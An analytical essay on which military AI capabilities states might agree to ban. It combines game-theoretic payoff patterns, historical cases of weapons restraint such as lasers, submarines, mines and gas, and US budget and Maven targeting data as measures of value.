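# Which AI Capabilities Would States Give Up? Military Value, Economic Value and the Prospects for Bans

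## When would giving up an AI capability cost a state nothing?

Governments have accepted some limits on the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) far more easily than others. In November 2024 the American president, Joe Biden, and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024). Two years later, a conference on conventional weapons in Geneva failed to commit its members to binding rules on weapons that pick their own targets, and settled for two more years of work on a possible accord, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. The United States, which had accepted the limit on nuclear weapons, opposed binding measures in Geneva, as did Russia and Israel,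 according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its operator may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A drone whose pilot makes every decision to fire is not an autonomous weapon, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems a state uses to order, release or hold back its nuclear weapons.

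One explanation for the difference is that states give up a capability more readily the less it is worth to them. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, draw much the same rule from the history of arms control. States resist limits on a weapon that works well, gives unique access or decides battles, even when it can do great harm. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, yet chemical weapons are the ones most states have renounced. States have also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space and military bases out of Antarctica.

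Here, a state forswears a capability when it commits not to build or use it, whether by treaty, political pledge or settled practice. It then loses the capability's military value and economic value. Military value is what the capability adds to the state's power to win or deter wars, compared with the next best means of doing the same job. Economic value is what it adds to output or revenue, including revenue from other uses of the same underlying model.

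The hypothesis competes with Lamberth and Scharre's view that a ban's success also depends on feasibility, meaning whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and check on one another, and how many of them have to join. A government might therefore refuse to ban a weapon it hardly wants because it could never tell whether its rival was complying. The hypothesis would also be true by definition, and so predict nothing, if the only sign that a capability is valuable were that states refuse to give it up. Testing it requires a measure of value that is independent of how governments behave in negotiations.

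### Depth of cooperation

Restraint is costless when a state promises not to do something it would not have done anyway. For example, a landlocked state that promises never to have aircraft carriers will keep that promise, because it has no use for them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, offer a way to distinguish promises that require a state to change its conduct from those that don't. They define a treaty's depth of cooperation as the difference between what it requires states to do and what they would have done without it. Ideally, they write, depth would measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty secures. Because that benefit is so hard to identify, they instead compare the treaty's terms with an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, based on either the situation at signing or the trend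 of the preceding years. They admit that both estimates are crude.

Downs and colleagues were responding to a group of scholars they call the managerial school, who had found that states mostly comply with treaties with little enforcement. The managerial school concluded that enforcement matters little and that consultation and technical help are enough. Downs and colleagues accept the finding but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She hears few wrong notes at either concert and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaty required little.

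The Cold War examples that Downs and colleagues give support this fairly well. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States had none under construction, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. Its successor, SALT II, required real cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s demanded much more, and American, Japanese and Italian ships all exceeded its limits. START is harder to fit to their argument, because it cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that comparing those cuts with the earlier trend is unreliable, because the trend reflects the behaviour of a political system that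 no longer exists. They may be right, but their answer also shows how much a judgement of a treaty's depth depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty.

Perfect compliance with an AI pledge would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge mattered, and a cancelled programme would be stronger evidence. In November 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. (Bessent spoke of "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI since September 2026; it does not imply a system beyond human ability.) Neither government has explained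 how anyone would monitor compliance, and they have yet to settle which operations count as major, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, so nobody can yet say how much the promise would constrain them.

Giving up a capability can be useful even when a state loses nothing by doing so. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces rely on it, and that new limits often build on older ones. If the capability improves after a state promises to forgo it, keeping the promise can also become a sacrifice.

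### Four payoff patterns

How much a state loses by giving up a capability depends on its rival as well as on the capability. Suppose two states each choose whether to build a capability. There are four possible outcomes: both have it, only the first state does, only its rival does, or neither does. A state's payoff pattern is its ranking of these outcomes. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) treats payoff structure as one of three dimensions that explain when states cooperate with no authority above them.

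In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst. Each cell lists the state's payoff first and the rival's second. Both states have the same preferences.

In the *no conflict* pattern, abstaining is best whatever the rival does.

| No conflict | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| State builds | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the rival abstains, the state gets 4 by abstaining and 3 by building. If the rival builds, the state gets 2 by abstaining and 1 by building. These payoffs would fit a weapon that endangers its own crews and does its job no better than existing weapons. Oye calls this harmony and defines it by the "absence of gain from defection". A ban here takes nothing away from either state, and its depth is zero, because both would have abstained without it.

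The *stag hunt* is named after an example of Rousseau's, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a hare. In this game, a state wants to abstain if its rival abstains and to build if its rival builds.

| Stag hunt | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| State builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

There are two stable outcomes, both abstaining and both building, because in either one neither state gains by changing course alone. A state's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to abstain. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the rival abstaining, and treat the ranks as amounts. Abstaining then brings 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, and building brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so abstaining is better when *p* is above one half. Now suppose that facing an armed rival without the capability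 would be a disaster, worth −4 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 6/7, or about 86 per cent. A ban in a stag hunt can greatly change what states do, because two frightened states would otherwise both build. Above all, it needs a way for each state to see what the other is doing.

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each state is tempted to build whatever the other does, though both would gain from a ban.

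| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A state that builds gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival abstains, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival builds. Both states therefore build and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both abstained. A ban is valuable but fragile, because each state does better by cheating if it can escape the consequences.

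Such a ban can last if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose that if one cheats, the other builds for ever after, and let *d* be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Keeping the ban is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later year, or 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. The ban therefore holds if *d* is at least 1/2. If the payoff from being the only holder rises from 4 to 10, *d* has to be at least 7/8, so governments must be more patient to keep a ban on a more valuable capability. Downs and colleagues reach a similar result for tariffs. In their model, where each side starts with a tariff of 100 per cent, the threat of a two-period punishment is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The calculation also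 assumes that the contest continues after a state cheats. If one side could win permanently by cheating once, the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

In *deadlock*, each state prefers that both have the capability rather than neither.

| Deadlock | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| State builds | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both states build and each gets 3, whereas each would get 2 under a perfectly enforced ban. Inspections and penalties don't help, because both states are better off without a ban. They won't agree to one unless the payoffs change.

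A state that would not want the capability even if its rival had it is in the no-conflict pattern. If it wants the capability only when its rival has it, it is in a stag hunt. A state that wants the capability either way faces a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather neither side had it, and is in deadlock if it would rather both did. As a capability becomes more valuable to its holder, a state tends to move from no conflict towards deadlock, which is the reasoning behind the hypothesis. But two equally useful capabilities might differ in how much harm they do to a state when its rival has them, and that harm separates a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

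The patterns also show why an easy agreement may achieve little. In the no-conflict pattern, states sign readily but don't change what they do, and in deadlock they refuse to sign. A treaty can change behaviour only in the patterns between these two, where it needs inspection, punishment or both.

Real negotiations are more complicated than these tables. Two states may rank the outcomes differently, and under a consensus rule like that of the CCW, a single state with deadlock preferences can block all the others. Some capabilities fit none of the four tables. In the game of chicken, for example, each side wants to be the only holder but fears mutual possession most. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars use them to explain. According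 to *oye explaining cooperation under anarchy*, a set of study notes on adambrown.info, the political scientist James Fearon objected in 1998 that such games deal with how states enforce a bargain but leave out how they settle its terms. This is a serious gap for AI, because governments still disagree about what a rule should cover. The tables show what a government would have to want for a ban to be free, fragile or hopeless, but not what any government does want, and Downs and colleagues concede that such preferences are notoriously hard to observe.

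### Why AI is harder to sort than shells or mines

A land mine has one use, and a government that gives up mines can count its stock and destroy it. Much of modern AI consists of general-purpose models that can each do many civilian and military tasks, so a state can't give up just one use by declining to build the model. The same model might plan deliveries for a supermarket and supplies for an army. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and liken a ban on all AI to a nineteenth-century pledge of "No industrialization". Private companies and research organisations do most of the development, and it isn't clear which technologies count as AI.

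One model can therefore fit several payoff patterns, depending on which use the negotiators have in mind. A state that gives up the whole model loses everything the model does, including all its economic value, while a state that gives up one use loses only AI's advantage over the next best way of doing that job, which may be close to nothing. States have drawn this kind of line before. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it does not limit a laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre judge that the protocol has worked so far.

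Unlike destroying a stockpile, limiting how a model is used leaves the model in place. A government that has promised not to use it for some purpose may be able to break that promise by changing the software, out of its rival's sight. Lamberth and Scharre suggest some ways to check compliance, such as intrusive inspections, rules on physical features that outsiders can observe, and restrictions on computing hardware. Each of these makes the limit riskier for the state that accepts it, because an inspector who can confirm that a system obeys the rule may also learn where it is vulnerable.

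Governments also know that a use of AI that is worthless this year may be very valuable after the next model arrives. Lamberth and Scharre note that states unsure of what a new technology will do for them may prefer to keep the option of using it. A government may therefore refuse to give up a capability it has no use for now.

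## What has decided which weapons states gave up?

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, states condemned expanding bullets and bombs dropped from balloons but kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes. The scholar M. W. Royse concluded in 1928 that the more efficient a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. Crootof (2015) quotes him in *The Killer Robots Are Here* and thinks later history only partly supports his conclusion. Chemical weapons, for example, have proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is one of the most effective. Her article is one of three studies that try to explain more exactly why some weapons restrictions succeed and others fail.

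### Three models of restraint

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, considers the general principles of the law of war, such as the rule against unnecessary suffering, the main guide to which restrictions will succeed. He thinks they are too vague to explain the record on their own, so he adds six traits of the weapons: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, medical compatibility, disruptiveness and notoriety.

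He thinks effectiveness may matter most. A weapon can be effective because it reaches enemies that earlier weapons could not, or because it can win a battle or a war. Burning fuel gets into bunkers that few other weapons can penetrate, and states have restricted incendiary weapons only where civilians are concentrated, despite the suffering these weapons cause. Nuclear weapons can decide a war, and the states that own them have refused any specific rule on their use in combat.

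The evidence on novelty is mixed. States accepted early limits on air attack and chemical weapons but resisted them on submarines and nuclear weapons. The effect of deployment is clearer. States rarely ban weapons that their forces already use widely, though they sometimes accept limits on how they use them. States are readier to ban weapons that lack what Watts calls medical compatibility, meaning that field hospitals cannot treat the wounds with their usual methods. Disruptive weapons threaten an existing military or social order. Those who benefit from that order often try to ban such weapons, as the medieval Church did with the crossbow, which threatened mounted nobles. These attempts seldom succeed. Notoriety, or public disgust at a weapon, makes the weapon easier to restrict, and campaigners can increase that disgust.

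Crootof looks at bans in particular and counts one as successful if states enact it and it limits the weapon's use. Two of the eight factors she links to success are whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning its users cannot direct it at a military target or control its effects. She doubts that arguing either point does much to help a ban succeed. The law of war already forbids such weapons, campaigners make these claims about nearly every weapon they oppose, and states have kept nuclear weapons although almost everyone recognises that they are indiscriminate.

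She gives more weight to whether the weapon is ineffective and whether something else can do the same job. She finds that most failed bans tried to prohibit weapons that were both extremely effective and unique in what they could do. Her remaining factors are a clear and narrow prohibition, earlier regulation of a similar weapon, public concern, and commitment by enough states, including those that make and use the weapon. She calls state commitment the best indicator of success, but it explains little because it leaves open why states commit to some bans and not others.

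Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, build on both models and argue that a restriction has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the threat to political or military stability. Feasibility depends on having a clear rule that states can obey and verify, and on needing only a small number of states to join. They count any real restraint as a success, with or without a treaty, and find that legal status seems to make little difference. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, while the United States and the Soviet Union held back from neutron bombs without signing an agreement.

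In the table below, a plus sign means the feature makes restraint more likely, a minus sign means it makes restraint less likely, and ± means the evidence is mixed. A dash means the model has no separate criterion for the feature.

| Feature of the weapon or the rule | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon works well | − | − | − |
| Nothing else does the same job | − | − | − |
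| Armed forces already use it widely | − | – | – |
| It is new | ± | – | ± |
| It causes needless suffering or is indiscriminate | + | slight + | + |
| Its wounds defeat ordinary treatment | + | – | + |
| It threatens the existing order | − | – | + |
| The public objects to it | + | + | – |
| The rule is clear | – | + | + |
| A similar weapon is already under some rule | – | + | + |
| States can obey the rule in wartime | – | – | + |
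| States can verify compliance | – | – | + |
| Few states need to agree | – | – | + |
| The states that hold the weapon support the rule | – | + | + |

In all three models, effectiveness is a major obstacle to restraint. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because Scharre and Lamberth took their criteria partly from the other two, and all three studies rely on largely the same historical cases. The models also list many criteria without giving them numerical weights, which makes it easy to explain any outcome after the fact. Watts concedes that a single weapon can have some traits that favor restraint and others that work against it, and that politics, culture or even personalities may matter more than the weapon.

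Watts finds that states will more readily limit the use of a weapon they already have than ban it, while Scharre and Lamberth find that complete bans last longer than rules allowing some uses and forbidding others. Both findings can be true, because states may later break the kind of rule they are most willing to sign.

### Blinding lasers and submarines

The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans states from using or transferring weapons designed to blind permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions. As Crootof explains, the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. It also permits dazzlers, which blind people temporarily. American forces in Iraq used dazzlers in 2006 to stop drivers who ignored warnings at checkpoints.

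Almost every criterion favoured the ban on blinding lasers. No army had fielded one, and states could add a rule to an existing treaty, the CCW. Doctors could not restore victims' sight, and campaigners compared the new weapon with the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Most importantly, an army could still incapacitate its enemies with dazzlers or other weapons. Scharre and Lamberth add that the rule concerns what a weapon is meant to do, so changes in laser technology are less likely to make the rule obsolete. They see no obvious reason why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed, which suggests that people's horror at a weapon depends on more than how much harm it does.

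By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties and no recorded violations, and Crootof suggests that it may be the most successful weapons ban of all time. But it cost its members little. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development at the time, apparently intended mainly to disrupt optical sensors, which the protocol allows. The ban was not entirely free, since the United States cancelled a research programme on blinding lasers shortly before a meeting on the subject. Even so, the protocol asked states for much less than a ban on military lasers would have done. (Its value as a precedent for autonomous weapons is a separate dispute.)

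The submarine rules had much less in their favour. Britain depended on shipping and had a powerful surface fleet, so submarines threatened it more than they did most countries. According to Crootof, it tried to outlaw them at the Hague in 1899, with German support, and failed. After German submarines caused enormous losses in the First World War, Britain tried again at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 and failed again. The conference instead backed an American proposal that no one should destroy a merchant ship without first bringing its crew and passengers to safety. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 applied this rule to submarines, and a protocol of 1936 repeated it.

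A surface warship could stop a merchant ship, take its crew aboard or escort it to port. A submarine had no room for prisoners and could not escort a ship to port without giving up the stealth it depended on. Nearly all the major naval powers accepted the 1936 protocol, but Crootof reports that in the Second World War every state with submarines except Japan broke it to some extent.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on submarines might have lasted, because it would have been simpler to obey. They may be right, but Britain had proposed a complete ban twice and could not get one. Other states refused to give up submarines partly because they were valuable, and the compromise collapsed because it was hard to obey. These causes overlap, because a captain could have obeyed the rule by leaving merchant ships alone, but sinking them without warning was one of the most useful things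 a submarine could do.

Lasers and submarines differ on nearly all the criteria, so comparing them cannot show which criterion matters most. We can learn more from cases where a weapon's value changed while the rule stayed much the same.

### When a weapon becomes more valuable

Some bans have lasted partly because the weapon never became more useful. The CCW's first 1980 protocol prohibits weapons that injure people with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Glass splinters disable a soldier no better than metal ones, but they make the surgeon's work much harder. States could give up such weapons without losing any ability to fight. Watts thinks the ban may reflect the weapons' ineffectiveness as much as the suffering they cause.

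The 1899 ban on attacks from balloons began in a similar way. It prohibited dropping projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. Balloons drifted with the wind and could not bomb accurately. By the time states renewed the declaration in 1907, airships and aeroplanes had improved. Watts notes that France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the original, did not ratify the renewal. Within about a month of the outbreak of war in 1914, a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians.

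States did misjudge how air power would develop. Scharre and Lamberth say the delegates failed to foresee how hard it would be to defend cities against air attack. But the five-year limit suggests the delegates were also cautious, because some expected more accurate airships soon and did not want to give them up for good. Crootof explains the weak support in 1907 differently, saying that the words "other new methods" made the ban too broad. This also fits the value explanation, since states give up more under a broad ban on new methods when some of those methods look promising.

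A more recent test is the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines but allows anti-vehicle mines. By 2022 it had 164 parties, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines, according to Scharre and Lamberth. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth suggested in 2022 that many members might have felt after the Cold War that they were giving up weapons they weren't using anyway. They added that Russia's neighbours might come to see mines differently now that Russia was trying to seize territory in Europe. Finland and Ukraine had already suggested in 2014 that they might leave the treaty.

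On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their armed forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Finland followed in April, also citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which does not let a state withdraw during a war. President Volodymyr Zelensky had complained that Russia was not a member and used mines freely.

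Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, a 2008 treaty banning weapons that scatter many small bombs, on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to leave, and it too cited Russia and the need for effective means of defence.

These withdrawals are good evidence that restraint weakens when a weapon seems more valuable. The mines, the treaty's wording and its methods of checking compliance had changed little, but these countries had become more likely to have to stop an invading army. However, Norway, which also borders Russia, decided in 2025 to remain in the Mine Ban Treaty, and the great majority of the treaty's members, most of them far from Russia, stayed in too. Russia's absence from the treaty had also left its neighbours exposed from the beginning, so the case cannot show what they would have done if Russia had given up its mines.

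### What a count can show

Scharre and Lamberth list 44 historical attempts at arms control in a summary table, with each attempt's type, motive and outcome. The table does not include ratings of the weapons' military value, so it cannot show directly whether states kept the more valuable ones. Anyone who added ratings now would know how each attempt had ended, which could bias the ratings.

The motives offer a rough substitute. Unnecessary suffering means suffering beyond what it takes to disable an enemy, so a rule against it usually takes away little fighting power. Preventing such suffering was the only motive for ten attempts in the table with known outcomes. Nine succeeded at least in part, and the exception was the 1899 ban on gas shells. Eight other attempts were meant only to reduce civilian casualties. Five of these failed or soon lapsed, including the rules on submarines and air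 attack. One had mixed results, and only the treaties on mines and cluster munitions were generally successful.

This pattern fits the value explanation, because bombers and submarines often endangered civilians through the same abilities that made them useful. But the numbers are small, and submarines and mines each appear twice among the eight. Scharre and Lamberth also judged the outcomes before the recent withdrawals. The list leaves out weapons that nobody seriously tried to restrict, such as ordinary artillery. Many of these are highly effective, so including them might strengthen the pattern.

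### Useful weapons that states held back

The value explanation fits gas less well. Even when gas kills few soldiers, the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot accurately. In the Second World War all the major powers had chemical weapons, yet they hardly used them on the battlefield. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint largely to fear of reprisal. Many states had ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas, on the condition that it would no longer bind them if an enemy used gas first.

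Governments were less restrained when their victims could not respond in kind. Japan used gas in small amounts against China, which had no chemical weapons. Egypt later used it in Yemen, and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria used it against its own people. These governments would have had no reason to use gas if it were worthless, so uselessness alone can't explain why others held back.

A defender of the value explanation can answer that fear of reprisal was enough only because gas promised so little. In 1915 the armies did not yet know how well gas would work and were desperate to break the stalemate on the Western Front, so they used it despite the 1899 ban on gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and did not decide the outcome. By 1939 the armies knew this. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, but against enemy-held ports rather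 than the landing beaches, where it expected explosives to work better.

The value explanation therefore has to be about what a state gains from a weapon after its rival has responded. A weapon may be very useful to the only side that has it and nearly useless once both sides use it. As the payoff patterns showed, both states can then be better off with a ban, even though each would prefer to be the only one with the weapon.

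By contrast, states failed to hold back from bombing cities, even though it achieved much less than its supporters had promised. At the start of the Second World War, Britain, France and Germany all accepted an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt not to bomb civilians. Germany then bombed Poland, which could do little to retaliate, but held back from attacking British cities. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Germany began the Blitz, and both sides went on to bomb each other's civilians deliberately, but morale did not collapse in either country.

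Scharre and Lamberth explain the difference between gas and bombing with an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Enemies who can't negotiate may still restrain themselves if there is a line that is obvious to both. "No gas" is such a line. A rule allowing attacks on factories and railway stations but not on the houses around them was much harder to follow, because bombers were inaccurate and each side could take the other's mistakes for deliberate attacks.

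This is strong evidence that feasibility matters in its own right. It does not rule out a role for value, because many air officers believed before the war that bombing would work. Hugh Trenchard, the head of Britain's Royal Air Force, claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its material effect. Britain built long-range bombers partly because of that belief. What states expect from a weapon may therefore predict their behaviour better than what it later achieves.

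### Who decides what is useful?

Since expectations matter so much, a historian who knows how a ban turned out may be tempted to adjust the estimate of the weapon's value to fit. The explanation would then be true by definition. The literature gives some grounds for this worry. Crootof reports that many people credit the success of the chemical weapons ban to the weapons' low value for powerful states, but she also says the weapons have proved useful in many situations. She notes that the United States defended the military value of mines, while another scholar attributed the mine treaty's success partly to their declining usefulness.

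The best reply is to use evidence from before the outcome. Britain made its plans for gas before anyone knew whether restraint would last, and those plans show that it expected only a limited benefit. Scharre and Lamberth wrote about the growing appeal of mines three years before the withdrawals. Budgets, orders and training could also provide such evidence, and observers can measure deployment, Watts's criterion, before negotiations begin. But none of the three studies collects this evidence systematically for all its cases. Their shared view of effectiveness is a plausible reading of history, but they have not tested it in a way that could easily have proved it wrong.

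Another objection is that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on whether states consider it legitimate. In a 1996 essay on nuclear and chemical weapons, the political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence and military utility could not fully explain why states had refrained from using them, and that norms (shared standards of acceptable conduct) also shaped which weapons leaders considered usable. An army that regards gas as illegitimate will spend less on it and train less with it, and will then find it less useful, so the low value of gas is partly a result of the ban.

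Several facts support this view. Crootof observes that the Mine Ban Treaty helped strengthen the stigma against mines. In 2014 the United States, which had not joined the treaty, promised not to use mines outside the Korean Peninsula. Scharre and Lamberth point out that police regularly use expanding bullets, which many states forbid their soldiers to use, and that riot-control gas is legal against rioting civilians but illegal against enemy soldiers. These distinctions owe more to the history of earlier bans than to how well the weapons work.

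Norms seem weaker when the stakes are high. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in military law writing for the Hoover Institution, observes that many colonial powers claimed the ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars between European nations. She also finds that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. The countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty had accepted its norm for years but left when they felt threatened.

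The Hague declarations of 1899 allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. They restricted gas shells and attacks from balloons before either had proved effective in a major war, and both restrictions failed in the First World War. Afterwards the norm against gas recovered and grew into a ban on possessing chemical weapons. Air attack also continued to provoke moral outrage, and lawyers drafted new rules for it in 1923, but no government with a modern air force gave up its bombers. Since there was an early norm against both, the norm alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Unlike gas, aircraft had become essential to modern armies, although "no gas" was also a much simpler rule to follow.

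## Which AI capabilities are valued most, and how can that be measured?

Anyone testing the value explanation has to estimate what a capability is worth without looking at how governments vote on a ban. They can look at spending, how much armies and firms use the capability, what governments will sacrifice elsewhere to keep it, and what specialists think of it. Each measure has different flaws, so they are more useful together than alone. Most of the military figures here are American, because the United States publishes far more about its defence spending than China or Russia does. Other governments may rank the same capabilities differently.

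### Budgets and contracts

The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) asked Congress for about $1.45 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, $58.5 billion of this was for AI and for systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. The table lists the main parts of that sum alongside other requests for AI and cyber operations. These come from the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), and from Jamison's *CYBERCOM Seeks Funding Increase for AI-Driven Operations* (2026). Some items may overlap, so adding the amounts could count some money twice.

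| Item requested for 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Government-owned AI infrastructure, mainly computing | $46 billion |
| Cyber capabilities of all kinds, with or without AI | over $20 billion |
| Fitting AI into military platforms and daily work | $6.8 billion |
| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" | $2.4 billion |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network (targeting and battle management) | $2.3 billion |
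| Cyber Command's "AI for Cyber Operations" programme | $138 million |

The largest item is the least informative about particular capabilities, because the same data centres could serve intelligence analysts, supply officers and hackers, and nobody can assign the $46 billion to any one of them. The amounts also measure cost, and a cheap program may be worth more to an army than an expensive one. Growth can be a better guide to value. Cyber Command's AI programme is the smallest item in the table, but its request for the previous year was only $5 million.

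Budget labels can also mislead by greatly overstating spending on AI. The Pentagon's 2026 request included a record $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", but $9.4 billion of that was for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

The $46 billion is also still only a request, which the administration made through a separate $350 billion package that would need only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that House appropriators called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated". By November 2026 the package's prospects were tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the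 package into the regular budget, but most of the package still needs another vote.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. The Department of War requested $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", slightly more than for Maven, its best-known AI system, but says only that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. Governments have most reason to hide the programmes that give them the greatest advantage, so public budgets probably understate the capabilities they value most.

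### Intelligence analysis and target selection

Use in war is harder to fake than a budget label. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the American armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label drone footage.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and human analysts check the labels. An operator can then choose a target, compare the distance, time and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff previously did this work across eight or nine separate systems. Large language models now help analysts query the data and look for patterns over time.

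In the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS says this was ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

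These figures show that commanders want the system, but they are a poor measure of what it adds. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, bombs and the enemy's air defences, and it does not show whether the right targets were hit or whether destroying them helped win the war. The count of users may include people who open the software once a month. The officials who quote the figures also run the programme and are asking Congress for more money.

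A comparison from exercises in 2023 and 2024 comes closer to showing Maven's gain over the next best means. With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. The hundred-to-one ratio may overstate the gain because the corps was in an exercise rather than a war, though even a tenth of that saving would be large.

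The Pentagon awarded Palantir up to $480 million for Maven in 2024 and raised the limit to $1.3 billion in 2025, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected demand from military users to grow sharply over the next four years. By March 2026 every American combatant command was using Maven, and the deputy defence secretary had ordered that it become a permanent programme with its own funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *DoD Wants More Than $2B in Fiscal 2027*.

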